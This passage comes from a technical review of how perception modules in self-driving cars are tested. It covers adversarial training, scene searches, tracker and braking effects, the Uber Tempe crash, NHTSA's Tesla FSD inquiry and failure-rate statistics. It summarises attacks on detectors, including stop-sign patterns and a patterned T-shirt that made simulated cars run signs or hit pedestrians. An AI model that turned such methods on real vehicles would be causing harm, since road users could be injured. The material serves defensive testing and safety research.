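The first rule is the most useful. The detector did worse here when the car was close, although one would expect a nearby car to be easy to detect. The rule for success in the same situation is consistent with this. It requires the car to be more than about 11 m away, and applying it raises the share of correct images from 65.3% to 89.4%. An engineer could add close-up images of that car model to the training data, or check how the detector handles very large boxes.

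The last rule also raised the failure rate on new images, so at least some of its conditions must matter, even though its mix of three car models and several narrow colour ranges looks like a coincidence. Removing the conditions one at a time would show which ones matter.

A rule can use only the parameters that someone recorded. In the junction scenes, the game added pedestrians that the program hadn't specified, and the detector often reported them as cars. Kim and colleagues think this is why the anchors method did poorly there.

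An incorrect image also isn't the same as a missed car. Kim and colleagues marked an image as correct if its F1 score was above 0.8, where

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If an image contains one car and the detector finds it but adds one false box, the score is 0.67 and the image counts as incorrect. An image with four cars still counts as correct when the detector misses one and adds no false boxes, because the score is 0.86.

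The rules also don't explain most of the failures. Suppose a detector fails on 330 of 950 images, and a rule matches 40 images, 35 of them failures. The rule is right 88% of the time but accounts for only 11% of the failures. Kim and colleagues found that their failure rules had very low recall on the test scenes, sometimes zero. They kept the camera in one place for each situation, so a rule may not hold on another road.

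| | Pixel attack | Scene-level attack |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The image file and, for the strongest attacks, the detector's parameters | A renderer and the detector's outputs |
| Numbers to adjust | 921,600 for an image of 640 by 480 | 8 in SADA, 14 in Zeng and colleagues' Blender test |
| Plausibility | A small budget keeps the object recognisable | Someone has to check that the scene could occur and that people can find the object |
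| Diagnosis | How stable the answer is near one image | Which settings go with failure |
| Usual repair | Train on attacked images | Train on the scenes that the search found |

### Training against pixel noise

The standard repair for pixel attacks is adversarial training, which shows the detector attacked images with their correct labels. As Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, describe it, two searches run against each other. In simplified form, training solves

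min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

θ stands for the detector's parameters, y for the true boxes and classes, and L for the detection loss. For each batch of images, the attack first finds noise that raises the loss. The training step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on those noisy images. If the attack takes ten steps, each update needs about eleven backward passes instead of one.

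A detector's loss has several parts, so whoever trains it must choose which parts the training attack targets and with what budget. Lébé and colleagues say that this choice can limit how well the training protects against other attacks. For example, a detector trained against attacks that make it mislabel objects may still fail to detect objects under a vanishing attack.

Adversarial training also tends to make the detector worse on ordinary images. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reviews several schemes for detectors and reports that accuracy fell in all of them. RobustDet is designed to reduce this loss of accuracy by estimating whether an image is clean or attacked and using different network weights for each. According to the same review, it does better than two adversarial training schemes on both clean and attacked images. But in the tests of *COCO-O*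 (2023), a benchmark of unusual pictures, RobustDet scored 31.0 on ordinary COCO images, compared with 42.0 for standard SSD.

Adversarial training can quickly reduce accuracy on clean images, as a recent result from the related task of visual place recognition shows. In this task, a model works out where a photograph was taken by matching it to stored ones. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reports that three rounds of plain adversarial training lowered two models' clean accuracy by 9.5 and 6.9 points. The method in its title lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4 points over the same three rounds. At its most robust, that method scored 47.3 and 55.3 under attack and lost less than 5 points on clean images. Plain training scored higher under attack only after losing 13 to 14 points. Much of the loss may therefore come from the training method,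 although the numbers may differ for detectors.

Lébé and colleagues limit the detector's sensitivity through its architecture. They rebuild most of SSD so that

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ ≤ K · ‖δ‖

where g is the part of the network that assigns classes and K is a fixed constant. If K is 1, noise with an L2 size of 2 can move the outputs by at most 2. A setting in the loss then trades ordinary accuracy against robustness. After adversarial training, this version scored up to 15 mAP points higher than an adversarially trained SSD on attacks that neither had met in training. The design leaves the part that places boxes unconstrained, and it doesn't cover transformer detectors, because nobody has a settled way to impose such a limit on attention layers.

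### Training on discovered scenes

The repair for scene failures is simpler. The tester adds the images that fooled the detector to its training set and continues training. Shetty and colleagues did this with their edited photographs, adjusting only the last two layers of YOLOv3 in the COCO experiment. The table gives mAP on unedited photographs from COCO, PASCAL VOC, and UnRel, a collection of objects in unusual situations.

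| Further training on | COCO | VOC | UnRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original photographs only | 46.2 | 66.9 | 38.8 |
| Edited photographs, four rounds | 47.1 | 67.7 | 40.8 |
| AutoAugment (automatic changes to the whole image) | 47.0 | 67.6 | 40.4 |
| AutoAugment and one round of edits | 47.8 | 68.1 | 41.5 |

The adversary made the edited photographs in this table by changing the appearance and position of two objects in each. This attack had lowered the original detector's score by about 35 points, but training on the edited photographs improved results by only one or two points. The small gain isn't surprising, since ordinary photographs contain few objects as odd as the edited ones. The gain was largest on UnRel, where unusual cases are common. AutoAugment did nearly as well without searching for this detector's weaknesses, but combining the two methods worked best.

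On driving images the gains were smaller still. Mean average precision rose from 50.7 to 51.4 on BDD100k, a set of US street scenes, and from 34.7 to 35.1 on street scenes from Chinese cities. Letting the adversary also move the objects made both results slightly worse, perhaps because a moved car often looks wrong on a street. All these scores are for unedited photographs, so they don't show whether the retrained detector would withstand another round of edits.

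Attaoui and colleagues got a larger improvement with DESIGNATE, which searches for simulated scenes and uses a GAN to make them realistic. They retrained their segmentation network on its original 2,975 photographs plus up to 900 generated images, then tested it on 500 real photographs from the same dataset as the original photographs. They repeated this ten times for each method. The table gives the IoU for car pixels.

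| Added to the training set | Median | Worst quarter at or below |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, original network | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| Nothing, trained for longer | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Photographs with edited weather (TACTIC) | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Random scenes, made realistic | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Searched for low scores only, made realistic | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Searched for low scores and variety, plain simulator images | 0.86 | 0.73 |
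| Searched for low scores and variety, made realistic | 0.90 | 0.80 |

Searching accounts for 0.05 of the total gain of 0.08, longer training alone for 0.02, and random scenes for 0.01. A search for low scores alone found worse failures, but training on them helped less, so variety seems to matter more than severity. Retraining helped most on the hardest photographs, raising the 5th-percentile score from zero to 0.34.

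A detector might gain more or less than this segmentation network. On Mars images the same method raised the median overlap from 0.44 to 0.53, compared with 0.49 for random scenes.

### Does training on noise help with new scenes?

*COCO-O* provides one direct test, using 6,782 internet pictures of everyday objects in bad weather or as sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos and handmade models. Standard SSD scored 18.7 and RobustDet 13.7. Each kept about 44% of its score on ordinary photographs, so training against noise gave no extra protection, and RobustDet did worse because it was already less accurate on ordinary photographs. However, only 961 of the pictures show weather, and the scores are averages over all six kinds of picture, so the result for fog or snow alone could differ.

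There is also evidence that training on noise can help. *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) introduced Det-AdvProp, which trains on attacked images mainly to improve ordinary accuracy. It uses separate normalisation settings for clean and attacked images, so that the noise doesn't disturb what the network learns from clean ones. The method raised mAP by 0.8 to 3.8 points on images with natural corruption and by 0.2 to 1.3 points on photographs from a different dataset. In the *COCO-O* tests, it raised mAP from 40.2 to 40.8 on ordinary photographs and from 22.0 to 22.9 on the unusual ones.

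Neither RobustDet nor Det-AdvProp shows that one repair can handle both attacks and unusual pictures. RobustDet was designed to resist attacks and did worse on unusual pictures. Det-AdvProp improved detection on such pictures, but it was not designed to resist attacks.

Training on restyled photographs raised Faster R-CNN's score on *COCO-O* from 16.4 to 20.4 but lowered its score on ordinary photographs by 0.7 points. The gain on *COCO-O* is far larger than Det-AdvProp's, although the benchmark favours this method because it contains so many cartoons and paintings.

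Training against pixel attacks probably helps little with new poses, because turning a car can change the image far more than such an attack does. Suppose the turn changes each of the 30,000 colour values in a patch of 100 by 100 pixels by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The L2 distance between the two images is then about 17, while the example attack in Lébé and colleagues' paper has a budget of 2. Training against noise of that size does not require the detector to recognise the turned car. Recent tests of this on detectors are hard to find, and Lébé and colleagues test robustness to pixel attacks but not to changes of pose or weather.

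There is even less evidence on whether training on new scenes protects against pixel noise. Shetty and colleagues and Attaoui and colleagues report retraining results for ordinary photographs without adversarial noise. The retraining by Shetty and colleagues seems unlikely to protect against noise, because it adjusts only the last two layers and leaves the feature extractor unchanged, and the transfer results of Xie and colleagues suggest that noise does much of its damage there. To settle the question, someone could train one copy of a detector on noise and another on discovered scenes, then run both attacks on each.

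## When does a missed object become a driving failure?

A detector that misses a pedestrian in one frame usually processes another frame about a twentieth of a second later. The miss leads to a collision only if it persists across frames, it happens where the car still needs to react, and no other system in the car compensates for it.

### From a missed frame to a collision

After detection, a tracker joins the boxes from successive frames into tracks, each of which records one object's position and speed. Trackers commonly use a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's position in the next frame and corrects the prediction when a matching box arrives. If no box arrives, the tracker updates the object's position from the prediction alone. It starts a track after H consecutive detections and deletes it after R consecutive misses. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous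 Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) gives H = 4 and R = 6 for Apollo, H = 3 and R = 5 for Autoware, and R = 40 for a tracker from a research paper.

Radar or LiDAR may also detect an object that the camera has missed, unless an attacker has deceived both. Prediction and planning come next, and a wrong prediction can be as dangerous as a miss, even if the box is perfect. Finally, the brakes need room. A car travelling at speed v with deceleration a stops in a distance of

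d = v² / (2a)

Wang and colleagues use 6 m/s² for maximum braking and 3.4 m/s² for ordinary safe braking. The last column is based on an assumed camera rate of 20 frames per second.

| Speed | Distance at 6 m/s² | Distance at 3.4 m/s² | Frames between the two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 10 m | 18 m | 14 |
| 30 mph | 15 m | 26 m | 17 |
| 35 mph | 20 m | 36 m | 20 |
| 65 mph | 70 m | 124 m | 37 |

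Suppose a car with Apollo's tracker settings approaches a stop sign at 35 mph, covering 0.78 m per frame. It is already tracking the sign when the detector starts to miss it at 42 m. After six misses, the car is 37.3 m away and the tracker deletes the sign's track. If the detector then finds the sign again, four detections restore the track at 34.2 m. The car now has to brake at 3.6 m/s² instead of 3.4, a difference a passenger would hardly notice.

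To make the car run the sign, an attacker has to keep the track from coming back until the car is 20.4 m away, about 28 frames (1.4 seconds) after the first miss. The attack still works if the detector finds the sign in some of those frames, as long as it never finds it four times in a row after the track is gone. With R = 40, the tracker deletes the sign's track only after two seconds of misses, during which the car travels 31 m.

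At 65 mph, failing to detect a stationary car ahead matters when the car is 70 to 124 m away. The stop-sign stickers of Zhao and colleagues worked at up to 25 m.

### Attacks that fooled the detector but not the car

Wang and colleagues tested whether published stop-sign attacks can make a car run the sign. They printed full-size signs using three attacks, including the one by Zhao and colleagues, and filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m along the direction of travel. They measured how often four detectors found each sign in nine distance bands. In a simulator, they then randomly deleted detections to match these rates, while a tracker, Apollo's planner and standard controllers drove the car at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

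The car stopped in every run, although the most successful attack had a 71.2% success rate against the detector, because misses were rare at the distance where the car had to start braking. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to stop, and at 15–20 m YOLOv3 still detected the sign made by Zhao and colleagues in 90.4% of frames. If frames are independent, the chance of missing the sign in six given consecutive frames is less than one in a million.

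The detector-level success rates are raw, and the attack gain is much smaller in most cases. Wang and colleagues average the miss rate over the nine bands, and their figures for the ordinary sign can be averaged the same way. The gain is in percentage points, and all other values are percentages.

| Attack | Detector | Altered sign missed | Ordinary sign missed | Attack gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
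| RP₂ | YOLOv2 | 71.2 | 66.4 | 4.8 |
| SIB (Zhao and colleagues) | YOLOv3 | 53.1 | 44.5 | 8.6 |
| FTE | YOLOv3 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 8.8 |
| FTE | YOLOv5 | 41.0 | 26.0 | 15.0 |
| SIB (Zhao and colleagues) | Faster R-CNN | 5.2 | 0.0 | 5.2 |

The attack with the highest success rate therefore has the smallest gain over no attack. YOLOv2 never detected the ordinary sign from beyond 20 m, so most of the misses counted in the 71.2% would have happened without an attacker. Counting such misses as successes explains much of the gap between attack success against the detector and against the whole car.

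The finding of no violations is also less general than it sounds. Each combination had only ten runs, and ten runs without a violation are compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%. The braking distances also assume maximum braking. When Wang and colleagues limited braking to 3.4 m/s² at 35 mph, the unimproved FTE attack on YOLOv5 caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50% with Autoware's. A later table includes only cases where the car always stopped for an ordinary sign, and it leaves out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph and YOLOv3 at 35 mph. This suggests that the car sometimes ran ordinary signs in those cases, although the first table reports no violations for them.

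Deleting frames independently probably also makes the attacks look weaker. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same view, so real misses tend to be consecutive, and consecutive misses cause the tracker to delete a track.

### Putting the misses where they matter

Wang and colleagues then designed an attack, SysAdv, that accounts for how a car approaches a sign. An attacker who computes a pattern for many distances usually samples the sign's size in the image uniformly from a range. But a sign of width L at distance D is s = Lf/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s², so a car records far more frames of a small, distant sign than of a large, near one. SysAdv samples sizes in this proportion. It also excludes distances too short for the car to stop and distances at which the detector would miss an ordinary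 sign.

| Attack and detector | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ on YOLOv2 | 100% | – | – |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | – |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

The table gives the share of runs in which the car ran the sign, which was zero for the original attacks. The 10% figure needed an extra smoothness term in the loss. For FTE on YOLOv5, the average miss rate rose from 41.0% to 62.3%, while the number of runs in which the car ran the sign at 35 mph rose from zero to all ten. In the 20 to 25 m band, just before the last point where the car could stop, the miss rate rose from 11.8% to 93.4%.

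Pedestrians were easier to hide from the car than stop signs. A patterned T-shirt from earlier research, used unchanged, led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and SysAdv raised this to 82%. The comparison doesn't include a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so the pattern may not have caused all of these collisions. Even so, the finding that published attacks don't change the car's behaviour applies to stop signs at moderate speeds, and manufacturers shouldn't assume it also applies to pedestrians.

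### Good scores and bad driving

Long runs of misses are not the only perception errors that cause collisions. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, looked for errors that would earn a detector an excellent score and still make the car crash. They worked with lists of boxes instead of images, in five traffic situations in the CARLA simulator:

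1. Remove one car from the boxes for the whole drive and check whether this causes a collision.
2. If it does, shorten the gap in detection as far as possible while the collision still happens.
3. Restore some of the missing boxes with small errors in position and heading. Keep the change if the score improves and the car still crashes.

One score is the nuScenes detection score. Another version, used in the table's last two columns, also penalises the longest unbroken run of misses.

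| Situation | Missed and found boxes after step 2 | Missed and found boxes after step 3 | Mean position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following a car | 172 and 293 | 63 and 410 | 0.55 m |
| Following a car that overtakes | 69 and 613 | 35 and 674 | 0.05 m |
| Overtaking | 63 and 278 | 2 and 339 | 0.21 m |
| Right turn | 70 and 747 | 6 and 807 | 0.14 m |
| Left turn | 48 and 330 | 1 and 383 | 0.12 m |

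In the left turn, one missed box combined with position errors averaging 12 cm was enough to cause a driving failure. The miss alone can't have deleted the track, because the tracker keeps an object for one second without detections. In some attacks, the search shifted successive boxes step by step, which pulled the track away from the real car. The errors were concentrated in the moments when the two cars were close, which an average over the whole drive hides.

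Most of these error sequences scored better than 99% of the real results of BEVFusion, the detector used for comparison. Small random changes to the sequences usually prevented the collision. Sadeghi and colleagues had tuned the system until 100 random draws of typical errors caused no collision in any situation, but that result is compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3%, which would be intolerable on a road. Their search shows that dangerous errors exist close to typical ones, but nobody yet knows how often a real detector produces them.

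### Learning a detector's mistakes

To keep such a search realistic, *EMPERROR* (Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to imitate a particular detector's mistakes. The network takes a map and the true positions of all objects, and produces a list of boxes with the kinds of misses, false boxes and position errors that the detector makes. It processes the whole scene at once, so it can reproduce patterns such as several boxes for one car at different depths.

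A set of random numbers, z, determines which mistakes appear. For each scene, the network learns the mean μ and standard deviation σ of every number in z. The search then solves

maximise C(z) subject to |zᵢ − μᵢ| ≤ κσᵢ for every i

where C rises as the planned path comes closer to another object. A larger κ allows rarer mistakes. The error model and the planner are both differentiable, so the search follows the gradient. The table shows the percentage of nuScenes scenes in which the planned path hits something within three seconds.

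| Detector | Its real output | Typical imitated errors | Searched, κ = 1 | Searched, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40 | 3.56 | 4.27 | 5.88 |
| BEVFormer | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 | 6.20 |
| StreamPETR | 3.40 | 3.58 | 4.77 | 6.28 |

Hanselmann and colleagues report that their search increases the collision rate by up to 85%. That figure is for BEVFormer, whose rate rises from 3.36% to 6.20% of scenes, or just under three percentage points, so the planned path still avoids collisions in about 94% of scenes. The planner is a simple prototype that collides in more than 3% of scenes when given the detectors' real output. Without a collision rate for perfect detections, it is hard to say how much of that is due to perception.

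The errors in the successful attacks were about as large as DETR3D's real errors on the same recordings, or smaller. This is good evidence that each error is plausible by itself, but weaker evidence that the errors are plausible in combination, because z has 32 numbers per object and many of them could be unusual at once, although the search penalizes this.

Both this search and the one by Sadeghi and colleagues start from bounding boxes, and neither shows that any real scene would make the detector produce them.

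### Searching through traffic

*AdvSim* (2021) instead changes the paths of other road users within physical limits, simulates the resulting LiDAR scan, and runs the complete driving system on it. When one car swerves, it may hide another from the sensor. A search that gives the planner the true position of every car can't find failures caused by this. The method treats the driving system as a black box. It found thousands of dangerous scenarios across several LiDAR-based systems.

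*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates camera video of dangerous traffic to test end-to-end driving models, which learn to turn camera images into a planned path as one system. The program picks a car in a nuScenes recording, proposes new paths for it and scores them by how closely they approach the test car without hitting it. It then varies the best paths and repeats the process. A neural renderer produces video of the result for all six cameras. The program discards any scene in which the test car would crash while following its original path, so every remaining scene has a safe solution.

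The table gives the average collision rate of the planned paths, in per cent.

| Model | Original video | Same traffic, re-rendered | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.29 | 0.32 | 3.95 |
| VAD | 0.26 | 0.37 | 7.05 |
| SparseDrive | 0.107 | 0.156 | 1.026 |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.099 | 0.163 | 1.671 |

The re-rendered video is the better baseline because it has the same rendering faults as the adversarial video. Collision rates on the adversarial video are about 7 to 19 times as high as on the re-rendered one. In the two failures that Xu and colleagues analyse, UniAD seems to have wrongly predicted that a car in the right-hand lane would turn right, when it went straight on. It isn't clear that improving the detector's mAP would have helped.

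In this test, each model plans three seconds ahead while a recorded scene plays, but the plan is never carried out. A planned collision counts as a failure even if the car would have corrected its path moments later. Xu and colleagues found that scenes that made one model fail also made another fail 45% to 85% of the time. However, each scene contains about 39 test moments, and a planned collision at any of them counts as a failure. Without the failure rate on unselected scenes, it is unclear how much of this overlap is due to transfer.

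### The pedestrian in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system first classified her as a vehicle. It then switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", and later between "bicycle" and "other", but never classified her as a pedestrian.

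Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It therefore treated her as stationary or as travelling along the road, and never identified her as crossing it. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected the pedestrian, some 110 m away. Braking at 6 m/s², it could have stopped in 32 m. The system did not identify an imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then delayed braking for one second because Uber had built in a pause to avoid reacting to false alarms. The car hit her at 39 mph, whereas braking at 6 m/s² without that pause would have cut the impact speed to just over 20 mph.

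The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The perception system repeatedly misclassified the pedestrian, which erased the pedestrian's tracking history. A test that checks only whether a box covers the pedestrian would have passed most of those frames.

### Tesla's software in poor visibility

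Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, relies on cameras and requires the driver to stay attentive. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began examining FSD crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust to assess whether the system detects reduced visibility and responds appropriately. It upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026 (NHTSA, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026).

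In the crashes that NHTSA had reviewed by then, FSD did not recognise that its cameras were impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a passage about further crashes found in Tesla's responses. In each one, FSD "lost track of or never detected a lead vehicle in its path". NHTSA has not published the boxes or tracks behind these findings, so outsiders can't tell how long the detector missed each vehicle.

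The engineering analysis focuses on a different safeguard, the software meant to detect when the cameras have poor visibility. According to the opening summary from NHTSA (2026), the analysis examines whether this software alerts the driver in time to respond. At 35 mph, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react covers 23 m before touching the brake, and the car then needs another 20 m to stop. An alert that comes only after the detector has lost the vehicle ahead may therefore be too late.

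Tesla has updated the software since the fatal crash that prompted the inquiry, but Jalopnik reports that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes under review. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Nine crashes don't give a crash rate without the number of miles driven in similar conditions, so they can't show whether FSD does better or worse than a human driver in fog.

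In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for more data. The analysis was still under way in mid-October 2026 and covered an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Transport Topics notes that the analysis could give NHTSA grounds to seek a recall.

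## How should perception modules be tested?

NHTSA opened its Tesla inquiry after people had crashed. A manufacturer can look for the same kinds of weakness before it sells the car, and the experiments so far suggest a procedure:

1. List the scene parameters that matter within the operational design domain, with a range for each and, where data exist, how often each value occurs.
2. Write rules that exclude scenes that couldn't occur.
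3. Test a random sample of scenes, then search for failures.
4. Check that the failures are real.
5. Group them by cause.
6. Retrain the detector or change the design.
7. Test again on scenes that the search did not produce.

The random sample comes before the search because it may show that a search is premature. If the detector fails as often as YOLOv3 did on random SADA scenes, the tester should recheck the parameter limits and the 3D models before searching.

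### From the operational design domain to scene parameters

Suppose a company designs a shuttle to drive itself in one city at up to 35 mph, by day and night, in rain of up to 5 mm per hour. The company could translate these conditions into parameters as follows.

| Condition | Scene parameters | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 35 mph | Distance to the object | 10 to 80 m |
| Day and night | Date, time, street lighting | The whole year, 0 to 30 lux |
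| Rain | Rain rate, water on the road | 0 to 5 mm per hour, dry to puddles |
| City streets | Road layout, parked vehicles, bins, signs | The city's own maps and placement rules |
| Other road users | Type, position, heading, speed, clothing | Counts from recorded drives |
| The shuttle itself | Camera height and tilt, dirt on the lens | Tolerances from the factory and from service records |

The distances depend on how far the car travels while braking. At 35 mph, a car braking gently stops in 36 m, so the detector has to find a pedestrian before the car is that close. A limit of 80 m leaves time for the tracker to confirm the detection. Missing a pedestrian at 200 m would hardly matter at this speed.

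Some parameters depend on each other. In London, for example, the sun never rises higher than about 62 degrees. Sampling its height and direction separately would produce skies the city never has, such as a low sun in the north at midday. Sampling a date and time and then calculating the sun's position from them avoids this.

It's easy to make the list of things to test too short. According to meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a table in the draft UN rules on automated driving describes animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. The experts had still not agreed whether an animal counts as a road user, and some asked whether counting animals would mean a car had to respond to insects.

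Placement rules like those for bins and trees either accept or reject a scene, but a search can also score how plausible a scene is. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2023) did this for driving decisions rather than detection in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*. They trained a model to imitate drivers in recorded traffic, then rewarded the adversary's cars both for driving like that model and for endangering the test car. They warn that searches that reward only danger produce odd events such as rear-to-rear collisions, and "misleading safety reports".

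A perception test could likewise subtract points for rare combinations of parameters. However, recorded traffic contains few strange events, so the penalty would also steer the search away from scenes that are rare but real. A small penalty is probably safer than a large one.

### From failing images to causes

A search may return 800 failing images that all have the same cause. Attaoui and colleagues distinguish a scene, which is a single picture, from a situation, which is what similar pictures with the same prediction have in common. One example of a situation is a turning road with buildings and parked cars at the side. Testers should count situations, since the number of images depends mostly on how long the search ran.

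Software can group failures by scene parameters or image features. A detector can fail on similar images for different reasons, so testers should diagnose a few failures from each group and check the suspected cause on new scenes. If a low sun behind a cyclist causes misses, the detector should miss cyclists much more often in new scenes with that lighting than in the same scenes at noon.

How to fix a failure depends on its cause. If the training data contain few cyclists against a low sun, adding more examples may help. The retraining experiments suggest that varied scenes help more than extreme ones. But if the sun overexposes the image, retraining can't restore detail that the camera never recorded. The manufacturer then needs a better camera, another kind of sensor, or a narrower operational design domain.

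Testing the repaired detector on the original failures shows little, because it has now trained on them. It needs several new tests:

- New scenes with the same cause but other streets and objects show whether the repair generalises.
- A fresh search shows whether the repair has introduced a new weakness.
- A fresh random sample shows whether the overall failure rate has fallen.
- Ordinary photographs show whether the detector has become worse at its normal work.

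### Where pixel and patch tests belong

Pixel tests fit into step 3, alongside the random sample. Measuring how much noise the detection of each object withstands in every software version shows whether an update has made detections less stable. EBAD's weak results on DETR showed that testing with one attack isn't enough.

Zeng and colleagues found that pixel noise and physical changes expose mostly different failures in classifiers. Starting the scene search from images that fail under the least noise may therefore not find failures faster, so a tester should compare it with random starting points before relying on it.

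Patch tests can use the same rendered streets. The tester puts patterns on surfaces that an outsider can reach, such as signs, posters, clothing and the backs of vans. Each test needs to compare the pattern with a plain patch and with the bare object, and it should cover the distances at which the car has to react. The tester then runs the most damaging patterns through the complete driving system and tries a few of them on a test track.

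Scene-level and pixel-level attack tests should not be used to estimate how often a detector fails in ordinary traffic, because an attacker chooses when and where to act. If one street layout in 10,000 makes the detector miss a pedestrian, cars will seldom encounter it by chance, but someone who knows the layout can recreate it at any time.

### What a run without failures proves

One confirmed failure proves that a detector can fail, but a search can't show how often it will, because a better search finds more failures in the same detector. Attaoui and colleagues therefore leave engineers to judge, from their own knowledge, how likely each failing situation is.

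To measure a rate, testers need scenes drawn at random in the proportions in which traffic produces them. If the detector fails on a share p of such scenes, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded.

| Random scenes without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
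|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n.

Test scenes have to be independent, so testers should count separate encounters rather than frames. Ten minutes of video at 20 frames per second contains 12,000 frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and the video may show only a few dozen road users. Counting frames would make the upper bound on the failure rate hundreds of times too low.

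Repeated attempts also weaken the bound. A detector that fails on 1% of scenes has about a 5% chance of getting through a 300-scene test without a failure. If a team retrains it ten times without improving it, and draws 300 new scenes each time, the chance of passing at least once is about 40%. Reusing the same 300 scenes is worse, because the team will have repaired the detector on those scenes. The team should decide in advance how many attempts it will make, and use a larger final sample if it plans many.

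### Correcting for the search

Random sampling becomes expensive when failures are rare. With importance sampling, testers can draw dangerous scenes more often than traffic would and correct for this afterwards:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ · p(μᵢ)/q(μᵢ)

N is the number of scenes, and fᵢ is 1 if the detector fails on scene μᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. Scene μᵢ has probability p(μᵢ) in traffic and q(μᵢ) in the test, and its weight is the ratio p(μᵢ)/q(μᵢ).

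Suppose the detector fails only when a low sun is directly behind a cyclist, and traffic produces such scenes with probability 0.0001. A search has located this region. The testers now draw 80% of their scenes from it, in the same proportions as traffic, and the other 20% from nearby scenes that the detector handles correctly. Each scene in the failure region is 0.8/0.0001 = 8,000 times as likely in the test as in traffic, so each failure has a weight of 1/8,000, or 0.000125. In 1,000 draws there are about 800 failures, and

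800 × 0.000125 / 1,000 = 0.0001

This is the true rate, although the detector failed on 80% of the test scenes. If the testers repeated the whole exercise, the estimate would typically vary by less than 2%. Random sampling would need about 40 million scenes to match that precision.

The testers must know both probabilities. An evolutionary search has no fixed q, because each generation depends on the one before, and SADA's generator doesn't output the probability of each scene it produces. The testers can instead fit an ordinary distribution to the failures from the search, draw new scenes from it and weight those. The traffic probabilities have to come from recorded drives and weather data. If cyclists with the sun behind them are twice as common as the testers assumed, the true failure rate is twice their estimate.

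### A region that nobody searched

Now suppose the detector also misses every pedestrian with reflective strips on dark clothing, and traffic produces such scenes with probability 0.0003. The true failure rate is then 0.0004. If the test never samples these scenes, the estimate stays at 0.0001, a quarter of the true value. Repeating the test gives nearly the same estimate each time, so the result looks reliable.

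The testers could instead draw the other 200 scenes at random from all traffic. The estimate would then be correct on average but almost never correct in a single test. There is about a 94% chance that none of the 200 scenes comes from the second region, which leaves the estimate near 0.0001. If one does, its weight is about 5, because the test draws such scenes only a fifth as often as they occur in traffic. This one failure raises the estimate to about 0.005, more than ten times the true rate.

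A separate, larger random sample works better. In 30,000 random scenes, the testers would expect about nine failures from the second region and would almost certainly notice it. If they found no failures outside the known region, they could bound the failure rate outside it at about 0.0001. Adding the 0.0001 for the known region gives a total failure rate of at most about 0.0002.

### Describing scenes in Scenic

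Testers need a precise way to write these distributions down. Daniel Fremont and colleagues developed Scenic, the language that Kim and colleagues used to test SqueezeDet, for this purpose. A short program for the CARLA simulator might contain these lines:

```
param weather = Discrete({'ClearNoon': 8, 'ClearSunset': 1, 'HardRainNoon': 1})
ego = new Car
other = new Car offset by (Range(-4, 4), Range(10, 40)), facing Range(-20, 20) deg relative to roadDirection
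require ego can see other
```

The first line sets the weather, with a clear noon eight times as likely as either sunset or heavy rain. The second puts the test car at a random place on the road. The third adds another car 10 to 40 m ahead and up to 4 m to either side, turned by up to 20 degrees from the direction of the road. The last line rules out scenes in which the other car isn't visible from the test car.

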